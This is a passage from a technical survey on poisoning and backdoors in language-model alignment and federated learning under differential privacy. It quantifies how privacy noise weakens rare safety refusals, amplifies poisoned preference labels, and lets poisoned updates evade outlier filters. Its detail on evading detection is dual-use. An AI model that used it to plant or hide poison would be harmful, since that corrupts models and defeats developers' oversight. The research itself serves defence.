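Here ℓ is the distance over which the method treats inputs as similar, and c depends on the size of the dataset and on how strongly training discourages close fits. The warning sign is a spike in the curvature of the loss around the triggered input. With ℓ = 1 and m = c, poison at a distance of 1 has an effect of 0.30 and a warning sign of 0.092. At a distance of 0.1, the effect rises to 0.50 while the warning sign falls to 0.0025, about 37 times smaller.

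The penalty makes this kind of hidden poison less effective, but it always worsens the model's fit to its data. The proof covers only this penalty. Removing a poisoned record before training, for example, need not reduce accuracy, if the developer can find the record.

Private training can lower the performance of language models that write text by much more than the few points Waheed and colleagues measured. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, solved 14% of test problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 1.2% after DP-SGD at ε = 4 and 3.6% at ε = 50. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD at ε = 4 completely stopped an attack, but on tasks that required new abilities it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Both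 papers study attackers who steal fine-tuning data rather than poison it.

Private training seems to reduce performance less on some alignment tasks. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews. The private model received an average reward of 3.20 at ε = 4, compared with 3.45 for the best non-private model. The loss may be smaller than in the mathematics test because a pretrained model can already write positive reviews and only has to do so more often. Much of alignment training is probably like this, but teaching a model to recognise a new kind of dangerous request may not be.

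### Rare refusals can disappear too

A developer might add 67 demonstrations that teach a model to refuse questions about a newly discovered way to make a toxic gas from household products. The questions look like ordinary cleaning advice, and almost nothing else in the data resembles them. DP-SGD cannot distinguish these records from 67 poisoned ones because it uses only the length and direction of their gradients. If the results on film reviews carried over, private training could suppress the new refusal as effectively as it suppressed the backdoor.

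Most refusals would probably fare better. A request for bomb-making instructions resembles thousands of other harmful requests, so the model can learn from those to refuse even a rare wording. The lessons most at risk are exceptions, such as refusing a request that looks harmless, or answering a nurse's question about overdoses that resembles a request for self-harm advice.

Experiments on other tasks support this concern. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) reports that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones. In sentiment analysis, it reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. Records from small groups tend to have larger gradients, so clipping removes more of their influence, and the noise then affects them most. In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially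 Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on a rare one.

The same paper found no consistent extra loss for minority groups on two other datasets, so being rare does not guarantee a large loss. How difficult or unusual the records are also matters. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) similarly finds, through theory and tests, that private models most often misclassify examples with features that appear rarely in the data.

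The closest evidence from a text-writing model is about learning facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles newer than its pretraining data. For articles about AI, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims in the model's answers from 32.9% to 37.7%. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. In a separate test, a private model learned facts only if they appeared several times, and under stricter guarantees it did not learn them even at the highest frequency tested.

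The private models also tended to fill gaps with false statements instead of leaving them blank. A model that fails to learn an unusual refusal may similarly give a fluent, harmful answer, because it has no signal that the refusal is missing. An average safety score might not reveal the problem if few test questions call for such refusals.

Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably disturb facts the model had learned earlier without privacy. A developer could therefore first teach rare refusals, using staff-written examples that contain no private information, and then train privately on users' data. Nobody seems to have tested whether refusals survive as well as facts do. They may not, because Li and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour.

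No published experiment seems to have tested DP-SGD on poisoned safety data. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares private alignment methods only by how well the aligned models perform, and recommends combining DPO with DP-AdamW, a private version of the common optimizer AdamW. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* measures harmlessness while varying the number of preference pairs about privacy in the training data, but it does not train with privacy noise.

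The safety fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues would be a good starting point for such a test because it already combines refusals with a backdoor. Researchers could add an equal number of legitimate but unusual refusals, then train with ordinary SGD, clipping alone, and DP-SGD at several noise levels. If the backdoor and the unusual refusals disappeared at the same noise level, private training would do little to separate poison from rare safety examples.

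## Privacy noise on preference labels

Randomly flipping some preference labels protects annotators' privacy, but once the developer corrects for the flips, a poisoned label has the same average effect as it would without the noise. If an attacker can avoid the random flips, each poisoned label counts for more than an honest one. The noise also makes dishonest annotators harder to identify.

### How a label trains the model

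A reward model gives every answer a score r. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores (the Bradley-Terry model):

$$\Pr[y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l] = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the annotator has an 88% chance of choosing it. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. DPO uses the same formula, but replaces the score with β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability it gave before DPO, and β is a constant.

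A swapped label reverses the direction of the training step and can also make it larger. Jiang and colleagues show that the size of DPO's step is proportional to the model's current probability that the label is wrong. If the model is 90% sure that y_w is better, a correct label scales the step by 0.1, while a swapped label reverses the step and scales it by 0.9.

### Random flips and how the developer corrects for them

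*Randomized response* is a survey technique from 1965 that suits preference labels because they have only two values. The annotator's device reports the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite label with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). Either report is at most e^ε times as likely under one preference as under the other, so the label has ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. At ε = 1, the device flips 27% of labels.

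The developer doesn't know which labels the device flipped, but does know how often it flips them. Suppose 10,000 users compare answers A and B, and 70% prefer A. At ε = 1, about 59% of the noisy labels favour A. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the true average is 0.4 and the noisy average is 0.185. To recover the true average, the developer multiplies the noisy one by

$$c(\varepsilon) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

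which is 2.16 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. The correction multiplies random errors too. On a closely divided question, the developer needs c(ε)² times as many labels for the same accuracy, or about 4.7 times as many at ε = 1 and 400 times as many at ε = 0.1.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, build the same correction into the training of reward models and DPO. When ε = 1, their loss function treats a noisy label of 1 as 1.58 and a noisy label of 0 as −0.58, so that the average over the random flips equals the true label. These values are 2.16 apart instead of 1, so changing a label after the noise is added has 2.16 times the usual effect.

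### Poison before the noise and after it

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 users are attackers who want B to win, and 70% of the other 9,500 prefer A. At ε = 1, every label counts as +2.16 or −2.16 after the correction. An honest user who prefers A counts as +1 on average, because the random flips cancel part of the 2.16. An attacker who tells the app "B" and lets it add the noise counts as −1 on average. An attacker who alters the app and sends "B" directly counts as −2.16 every time.

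| ε | Labels flipped | c(ε) | Estimated support for A if attackers lie before the noise | Estimated support for A if attackers skip the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.00 | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 27% | 2.16 | 66.5% | 63.6% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.08 | 66.5% | 58.8% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 20.0 | 66.5% | 19.0% |

These figures are averages over the random flips. At ε = 0.1, the estimate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points even without an attack. More users would reduce that random error, but they would not reduce the bias from the attack if 5% of users were still attackers.

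Even if every honest user preferred A, attackers who skip the noise could make the question look evenly split by controlling 32% of the accounts at ε = 1, or just under 5% at ε = 0.1. Attackers who lie to the app but don't skip the noise would need half the accounts at any ε.

Another correction formula would not solve the problem. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that every local method of estimating an average from yes-or-no answers has a similar weakness, provided each user sends a single message without further exchanges. Local privacy makes each message almost independent of the user's true answer, so the collector has to treat small changes in the messages as signs of large changes in the answers. An attacker can easily produce such small changes.

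The weakness gets worse when users choose among many options. For a survey of which word people type most, with d words in the dictionary, Cheu and colleagues find that attackers can distort the results roughly √d/ε times as much as they could by lying about their own words. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) show in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* that fake users can make items of their choice look popular in such surveys. The three countermeasures they tested worked well in some situations and poorly in others.

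### What the theory covers for alignment

Zhou, Wu and Orabona carry the comparison over to alignment. They measure the gap between the average reward of the best possible model and that of the trained one. With n labels, of which an attacker can set a share α, the gap is at most a constant times

$$\alpha + c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\zeta)}{n}} \quad \text{(poison before the noise)}$$

$$c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha + c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\zeta)}{n}} \quad \text{(poison after the noise)}$$

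where ζ is the probability that the bound fails. More data shrinks the square-root term, but not the term for poison.

If the 250 poisoned records in the running example are swapped preferences, α is 0.005. At ε = 1, the poison term is 0.005 if the swaps happen before the noise is added and 0.011 if they happen after. The square-root term is about 0.017 with 95% confidence, so the ordinary error from privacy is larger than the error from the attack in both cases. With ten times as many labels and the same share of poison, the square-root term would drop to about 0.005, and it would matter more whether the poisoning came before or after the noise.

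The constants make the bounds far too loose to predict actual harm. The theory assumes a linear reward, in which a fixed procedure turns each answer into a list of d features and training learns only the weight of each feature. It also assumes that the data vary in every direction the features allow. One of the constants is then at least d, so with 1,000 features the bound on the gap would usually exceed any possible gap. Without the assumption about varied data, √α replaces α, and 0.5% poison enters the bound as 7%. The formulas are useful mainly for comparing the two orders in which poison and noise can be applied.

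Like the theorems on robust estimation, the bounds offer little assurance against a backdoor with a rare trigger, and they cover only swapped labels.

Noise can still disrupt an attack that relies on very few labels. Suppose ten records contain a trigger, and the attacker swaps their labels before the noise is added. After correction at ε = 1, their combined pull averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 6. At ε = 0.1 the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 63, so the direction of the pull is close to random. This may help explain why label noise stopped nearly all backdoors in the image-classifier experiments by Razmi and colleagues. The same noise would disrupt ten honest labels about a rare danger just as much. An attacker who skips the noise gets a pull of 200 at ε = 0.1, with no randomness.

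### Changing the loss function

DPO's loss has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. If the model gives a 99.9% probability that one answer is better, a label favouring the other produces a loss of 6.9, and the loss keeps rising as that probability approaches 100%. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from χPO, a version of DPO with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, and replaces its loss with the squared difference between the model's probability and the label. This squared loss cannot exceed 1 when there is no privacy noise. Correcting for noise raises the limit, but it stays finite.

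This change lets them drop the linear assumption, although they still assume that the set of models they consider contains the best one. Their original bounds contained √α for poison before the noise and √(c(ε)α) for poison after it. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) shows that the same algorithm satisfies tighter bounds, with α and c(ε)α instead. For 0.5% poison before the noise, the new term is about 14 times smaller.

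Both papers assume that each label independently has a probability α of coming from a bad source. Zhou, Wu and Orabona use a model in which the attacker inspects the data before choosing what to change. Their model is closer to the case of an attacker who can look through the dataset and swap only the labels on one topic.

Weng and colleagues also argue, from known limits on simpler learning problems, that no algorithm can remove the extra factor of c(ε) for poison added after the noise. The same factor appears when the model learns from labels as they arrive, for example from chatbot users who are asked which of two answers is better. They find that log loss, which ordinary DPO uses, is nearly optimal when privacy noise is the only problem. Whether it has any comparable guarantee against poison is an open question.

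*Square χPO* also includes a version for central DP, which protects the prompts and answers as well. An attacker then cannot corrupt the data after the noise is added, and the errors from privacy and poisoning add together. Privacy multiplies the square-root term by 1 + 1/√ε, or about 4.2 at ε = 0.1, compared with 20 for local noise (ignoring constants). But the method requires sampling from all possible models, with higher probability for those that fit the data better, and there is no efficient way to do that for a neural network.

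### Experiments with a small language model

Zhou, Wu and Orabona tested the effect of the order of poison and noise on GPT2-large, an older, relatively small language model. GPT-4o wrote 1,697 financial questions, each with a cautious answer and a risky one, and the cautious answer always counted as preferred. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the cautious answers, then trained it on noisy labels with a corrected version of DPO. Llama 3 70B judged whether the trained model was better than the model before DPO.

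In the tests with poison, a random 10% of the labels were reversed, either before or after the noise was added. The percentages in the table are win rates, averaged over five runs.

| ε | Poison before the noise | Poison after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

At ε = 1 the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 5 points. The larger difference at ε = 0.5 is more convincing, and it fits the calculated strength of the labels. After correction, the labels keep 80% of their average strength at both values of ε if they are poisoned before the noise is added. If they are poisoned afterward, they keep 68% at ε = 1 and 49% at ε = 0.5. Part of the reason is that noise can flip some poisoned labels back to their correct values, but only if it is added after the poisoning.

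Poisoning the labels before adding noise did little damage here. At ε = 0.5, it lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points, from 65.8% to 64.4%. But the poison consisted of random flips with no trigger, which are much closer to careless annotation than to an attack. A real attacker would concentrate the flips on the pairs that matter most.

On the same data, with ε = 0.5 and 10% poison, SquareχPO won 67.0% of comparisons when the poison came before the privacy noise, and χPO with its usual loss won 64.2%. When the poison came after the noise, the two were practically equal, at 60.0% and 59.8%. In this test, SquareχPO's limited loss helped only against the weaker attack, where the poison came before the noise.

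### Finding a dishonest annotator

Reading a single preference pair rarely reveals a swapped label, so a defender may do better by examining each annotator's whole record. Suppose that honest annotators agree with the consensus on 90% of pairs. A poisoner who labels the same way but then flips 5% of the labels agrees on 86%. After randomized response at ε = 1, the rates are 68.5% and 66.6%, so the difference shrinks from 4 points to less than 2. Each annotator's agreement rate also varies more by chance.

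The next table shows how many labels per annotator the defender needs to catch half of such poisoners while wrongly flagging 1% of honest annotators.

| Privacy | Honest annotator agrees | Poisoner agrees | Labels needed per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90% | 86% | 300 |
| ε = 1 | 68.5% | 66.6% | 3,400 |
| ε = 0.5 | 59.8% | 58.8% | 13,600 |
| ε = 0.1 | 52.0% | 51.8% | 340,000 |

The noise at ε = 1 makes the defender's job about 11 times as large. The increase would be larger in practice, because the example assumes that the defender knows the true consensus. If five honest annotators judge each pair, the majority matches the consensus 99% of the time without noise, but only 82% at ε = 1.

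Cruder attackers remain easy to catch at moderate privacy levels. In the running example, each of the five attackers supplies 50 labels. If an attacker swaps all 50, about 16 of the noisy labels agree with the consensus at ε = 1, compared with 34 for an honest annotator. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would almost always catch this attacker. At ε = 0.1, the expected numbers are 24 for the attacker and 26 for an honest annotator, and the same test would catch the attacker only about 4% of the time.

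An attacker who skips the noise can also imitate its effect on the agreement rate. Without privacy, an annotator can disagree with the consensus on 10% of pairs and still look normal, so the five attackers can submit 25 labels against the consensus in total. At ε = 1, honest annotators appear to disagree on 31.5% of pairs, which raises the attackers' total to about 79. They can put all of these labels on one topic, and each has 2.16 times the effect it would have without privacy.

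Cheu and colleagues prove a related limit on what any analysis of the messages can achieve. Suppose the users are really split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and attackers control m of n accounts. The attackers can make the messages look as if there were an honest majority for one side, and the collector can't tell the difference. The size of that false majority is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

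Later defences for private surveys, such as LDPGuard and LDPRecover, are also subject to this limit unless they use information beyond the messages. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites both defences.

Cheu and colleagues recommend making it hard for users to skip the noise, for example by having the device prove that it is running unmodified software. That would remove the factor of c(ε), but it would not stop people from entering false preferences. A trusted developer could instead collect the true labels, check each annotator's agreement rate, and only then add the noise. The defender would again need 300 labels per annotator, and attackers could no longer change labels after the noise is added, but the annotators would have to trust the developer with their preferences.

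### Private DPO in practice

Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, randomises the training step instead of the stored label. Let ψ be the probability the model currently assigns to the label being wrong. In ordinary DPO, ψ sets the strength of the step. At ε = 1, PrivDPO instead uses ψ + 0.58 with a probability of 73% and ψ − 1.58 otherwise. The second value is always negative, so it pushes the model away from the preferred answer. The average is still ψ, so the noise doesn't bias training.

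These two steps are identical to those from randomized response with the correction of Zhou, Wu and Orabona, and they are again 2.16 apart. The main difference is that in PrivDPO the developer holds the true label, and the guarantee limits what people can learn about it from the trained model or its intermediate versions. An attacker can therefore lie about a preference but can't skip the noise. The guarantee covers one pass through the data, and each further pass adds another ε because it draws new noise. With randomized response, the developer can reuse the same noisy labels without further privacy loss.

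Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of 161,000 conversations with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, favoured the same answer as the annotator on new pairs.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized response without correction | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | 59.4% | 63.6% |

Ordinary DPO reached 64.8%, so privacy at ε = 1 lowered performance by little more than a percentage point. PrivDPO's advantage grew with model size. At ε = 0.5, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 65.2% with PrivDPO and 55.5% with uncorrected flips.

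DP-SGD, which protects the text as well as the label, did much worse, reaching only 55% on the 3-billion-parameter model even at ε = 16. Training also took six times as long as with ordinary DPO. But DP-SGD clips each record's gradient, which limits the influence of the text, and PrivDPO has no such limit. An attacker who writes a prompt with a trigger and two suitable answers keeps the same average effect under PrivDPO as under ordinary DPO.

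In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO against attempts to recover annotators' preferences from the trained model, not against poisoning. With ordinary DPO, the attacker gained about 10 percentage points more on training pairs than on new ones, a sign of memorisation. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, this difference was practically zero.

Reduced memorisation could in principle help a developer who still has the true labels to find swapped ones, because the private model might fit them badly, as in Du and colleagues' method for images. However, at ε = 1 the model in the table disagrees with more than a third of the annotators' choices on new pairs, so most of the badly fitted labels would be honest.

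The fine-tuning that normally comes before DPO can undo the protection, because it trains the model to imitate the preferred answers and so reveals which answers were preferred. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training on both answers equally. A swapped label then has no effect at this stage, but the model also learns to imitate answers that annotators rejected, some of which may be harmful. An attacker could supply a harmful answer to a prompt with a trigger, and the model would be trained to imitate it even if an honest annotator rejected it. DPO should then push the model away from that answer, but whether it would remove the backdoor completely is untested.

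Better optimizers may reduce the loss in alignment quality that comes from protecting whole records. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* reports up to 15% better alignment quality, as scored by a reward model, than earlier private methods at ε between 2 and 5, using DP-AdamW with DPO. The published pseudocode clips the combined gradient of a whole batch, not each record's gradient separately. If code followed it literally, one poisoned record with a very large gradient could determine the direction of the entire step before noise is added. A developer who wants protection against poisoning should therefore check that the software clips each record's gradient.

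## Noise added by contributors before a server checks their updates

In federated learning, the server looks for poison in the updates that contributors send. Contributors who distrust the server can add noise to their updates before sending them, and this noise can make a poisoned update look like an honest one. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a model that reads handwritten digits. The filter kept 4% of the poisoned updates sent without noise and 100% of those sent with it.

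### How a server looks for outliers

One very large update can move an average by any amount, so robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines two common rules. One is the *trimmed mean*. For each weight, it drops the β largest and β smallest proposed changes and averages the rest. If five contributors propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9, the ordinary average is 1.96, while the trimmed mean with β = 1 is 0.23.

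*Multi-Krum* compares whole updates. If up to f of the N contributors may be malicious, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server then averages the updates with the lowest scores.

Other defences compare the angles between updates or cluster them. Flame groups updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It discards the outliers, then clips the remaining updates and adds a little noise. FreqFed breaks each update down into frequencies, much as audio software does with a recording, and clusters the updates by their main frequencies. MESAS combines six measures, including distance and angle. DeepSight and FLShield examine how the updated models behave. DeepSight tests them on extra data that the server holds, while FLShield has contributors test one another's models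 and vote.

Most of these methods rely on honest updates resembling one another more than they resemble poisoned ones. That assumption can fail even without privacy noise, for instance when only one honest contributor writes in Welsh.

### Why noise hides more in a large model

Suppose two honest contributors both send the update (1, 0) and an attacker sends (0, 1). The squared distance between the honest updates is 0, and the squared distance from each of them to the attacker's update is 2. Now all three add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. The updates might become (1.08, −0.05), (0.93, 0.11) and (0.04, 0.97). The squared distance between the honest updates is now about 0.05, and the squared distances from them to the attacker's update are about 2.1 and 1.5, so the attacker's update still stands out.

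A real update has one number for every weight that training changes. The next table keeps the same three updates, fills the extra places with zeros and adds the same noise to every number.

| Numbers in each update | Squared distance between honest updates | Squared distance from honest to poisoned | Random variation between honest pairs | Cosine similarity of honest updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
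| 2 | 0.04 | 2.04 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 202 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,002 | 28 | 0.0001 |

The poison always adds 2 to the squared distance. The noise adds 0.02 per weight, and the random variation in that total grows with the square root of the number of weights. At a million weights, the variation is 14 times the gap of 2 the server has to detect. Comparing angles works no better, because every pair of updates is almost exactly at right angles.

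Adding more contributors doesn't solve this, because each update's own noise affects every comparison between it and the others, however many there are. But averaging the updates cancels most of the noise. In the average of 1,000 updates, the noise on each number has a standard deviation of only 0.003. The noise can therefore hide the poison from the filter while doing much less to stop the model from learning it.

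Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real updates. Without noise, the attackers' updates clustered tightly together and lay further from the honest ones. When everyone added noise, all cosine similarities fell to around zero and the distances overlapped.

### The 2021 conjecture

*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) examines whether local noise and robust aggregation can work together when some participants are "Byzantine", meaning that they may send anything, through malice or malfunction. It uses a standard condition under which a robust rule provably works: the standard deviation of an honest update, divided by the length of the true gradient, must not exceed a limit k that depends on the rule and the share of attackers.

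One of the most tolerant rules they considered, minimum diameter averaging (MDA), finds the n − f updates that lie closest together and averages them. Its limit is

$$k = \frac{n-f}{\sqrt{8}\,f}$$

With a million weights, the noise in the vector example has a length of about 100 and the true gradient has a length of 1, so the ratio of noise to gradient is about 100. MDA then meets the condition only if at most 0.35% of the contributors are attackers. With 100 weights, the ratio is about 1, and MDA meets the condition with up to 26% attackers.

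Larger batches help because each contributor needs less noise to hide one record among many. Guerraoui and colleagues show that, for a fixed level of privacy, either the batch size must grow with the square root of the number of weights, or the share of attackers must shrink at the same rate. They estimate that ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, would need batches of more than 5,000 records from each contributor. In the running example, 1,000 contributors hold 50 records each. If they kept their records and sent updates instead, and training changed 10 million weights, the square root would be about 3,200, far more than the 50 records each contributor holds.

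They also trained a tiny model with 69 weights to recognise phishing websites. Five of the 11 participants were attackers. With batches of 50, the model withstood either the noise or the attack alone, but MDA protected it noticeably less well against both together. With batches of 500, it withstood both together. Noise and protection against attackers can therefore be combined if the batches are large enough, although a large model may need batches too large to be practical.

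However, the condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. A rule that violates it might still be robust, so the result was closer to a conjecture than a proof that privacy and robustness do not combine in practice.

### A tight bound with three terms

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, replaced the conjecture with a bound on the error itself. Suppose n contributors hold m records each, up to f of them are attackers, and the model has d weights. Each honest contributor's messages satisfy differential privacy for a single record. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is at least

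$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}}_{\text{privacy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}}_{\text{both together}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\,G^2}_{\text{robustness}}$$

G measures how much the honest contributors' data differ from one another. The privacy term remains even if everyone is honest, and the robustness term remains even if nobody adds noise. The middle term appears only when the developer wants both privacy and robustness.

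Honest updates naturally differ by about G, so attackers can move theirs by a similar amount without standing out. To hide one record among m, a contributor adds noise of about 1/(εm) in any given direction. This makes honest updates differ more, so attackers can move theirs further without standing out. The term for this noise has the same form as the robustness term, with 1/(εm) in place of G.

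The middle term equals the privacy term multiplied by f/d, so it is the larger of the two only when there are more attackers than weights. If the contributors were estimating a single number, five attackers would make the middle term five times as large as the privacy term. In the running example, with 10 million weights and ε = 1, the middle term is about 0.000002 and the privacy term is about 4.

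The extra error from robustness looks small mainly because the error from local privacy is so large. In the proof, each record has a length of about 1, so an error of 4 means that the noise has hidden anything that could be learned from the contributors' data.

The small middle term also depends on using the right rule. Allouah and colleagues designed SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging), which examines every group of n − f updates, measures each group's spread in the direction where it is widest, and averages the group with the smallest result. Noise affects this measure less than it affects total distance. In the vector example, noise across a million weights has a total length of 100 but a standard deviation of only 0.1 in any direction chosen in advance. The best bound Allouah and colleagues have for more familiar rules, such as the coordinate-wise median, contains an extra factor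 of d, which would make the middle term five times the privacy term in the running example.

SMEA is far too slow for most uses. To leave out five of 1,000 contributors, it has to check about 8 trillion groups. A later variant, CAF, is much faster, according to *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026).

The proof of the full lower bound also covers only a narrow range of ε, below about 0.003 in the running example, although the middle term on its own holds for any ε below 1. The matching upper bound assumes a loss with a single lowest point and smooth slopes around it, which a language model doesn't have. Like the earlier theorems on robustness, the bound also gives little information about backdoors with rare triggers.

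### Trusted and curious servers

Allouah and colleagues find that privacy and robustness conflict when the server is curious, meaning it follows the rules but tries to learn about contributors from their messages. They contrast this with the earlier theorems on private and robust estimation, in which the server is trusted and privacy and robustness help each other.

Much of the difference comes from when the noise is added. A trusted server receives the true updates, removes the outliers and then adds noise to the result. A curious server must not see the true updates, so contributors add noise before sending them, and the server has to look for outliers in the noisy updates.

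A trusted server also needs much less noise, because it can hide each record among everyone's data rather than just one contributor's. If one trusted party held all 50,000 records in the running example, the privacy term would drop from 4 to 0.004.

The conflict remains even without a server. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) studies networks in which devices exchange noisy models directly with their neighbours. Defending against malicious neighbours introduces some error, and the privacy noise increases it.

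As with preference labels, the conflict between local privacy and robustness depends on whether attackers can skip the noise. Allouah and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which the two do not interfere if attackers can corrupt their data only before the noise is added.

### Performance on new data

The three-term bound measures how well the model fits the honest contributors' training data. Boudou and colleagues studied the generalization error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Privacy noise normally reduces this gap by limiting memorisation.

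With attackers present, they found that the effect of noise depends on how strong the privacy is. When privacy is weak, more noise increases the generalization error. Beyond some point, more noise reduces the error, eventually to zero. In the attack used in their proof, the attackers use the honest updates to infer whether a particular record is in the data, then choose their own updates accordingly. Noise makes a harmful update easier to hide, but enough noise prevents the attackers from learning whether the record is there.

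Their experiments followed this pattern for simple classifiers on synthetic data and handwritten digits, and roughly followed it for a small neural network on photographs. Each experiment used seven participants, because SMEA becomes very slow with more, and each honest participant had 200 records.

The second half of the pattern is little reassurance to developers, because a model that has learned nothing does equally badly on old and new data and so also has no generalization error. Boudou and colleagues add that the privacy levels used in practice usually fall in the weak range, where noise and attackers make each other's effects worse.

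### Early experiments that favoured noise

The first experiments on backdoors in federated learning mostly tested whether clipping and noise weaken them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that a backdoor survived contributor-level differential privacy if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Tighter clipping and more noise stopped the backdoor but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

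Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They trained a model on digits written by 3,383 people, while an attacker tried to make it read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Thirty people took part in each round, including the one attacker. Clipping every update to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a small amount of noise made up much of the difference. That noise was too weak to give meaningful privacy, which Sun and colleagues were not trying to provide.

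Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, then tested noise levels that did give a guarantee. They used similar digits from 2,400 contributors, and one attacker took part in every round.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping to a length of 3, no noise | 7% | About 90% |
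| Local DP, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues concluded that both forms of differential privacy defend against backdoors. Their results support that, but clipping alone worked about as well and reduced accuracy much less. When the task was telling positive tweets from negative ones, local differential privacy at ε = 1.9 cut the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy from 80% to 58%, not far above guessing.

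They also found that when the honest contributors added noise and the attackers didn't, the backdoor was more successful than it was without any privacy protection. The noise weakened the honest updates' influence on the model but left the poisoned updates intact.

### Testing filters on noisy updates

Li and colleagues tested how well six defences could pick out poisoned updates after contributors had added noise, which neither Sun and colleagues nor Naseri and colleagues did. In their main test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 30 of 120 contributors took part in each round, and six of those 30 were malicious. Half of each attacker's images had a white square near one corner. Honest contributors trained with DP-SGD at ε = 5, while the attackers either did the same or skipped the noise.

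Besides the attack success rate, they measured the retention rate, the share of updates that pass the filter. It shows whether a defence removes poisoned updates or just discards updates at random. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the share of poisoned updates kept, then the share of honest ones.

| Filter | Kept when attackers skip the noise | Attack success | Kept when attackers add the noise | Attack success |
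|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 100% | All | 96.6% |
| DeepSight | 4% / 100% | 10.7% | 100% / 100% | 95.6% |
| Flame | 2% / 70% | 11.4% | 37% / 59% | 69.3% |
| MESAS | 89% / 95% | 99.8% | 88% / 78% | 79.6% |
| FLShield | 45% / 44% | 91.9% | 37% / 40% | 82.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 98% / 42% | 100% | 36% / 57% | 77.5% |
| FreqFed | 98% / 42% | 100% | 7% / 69% | 12.1% |

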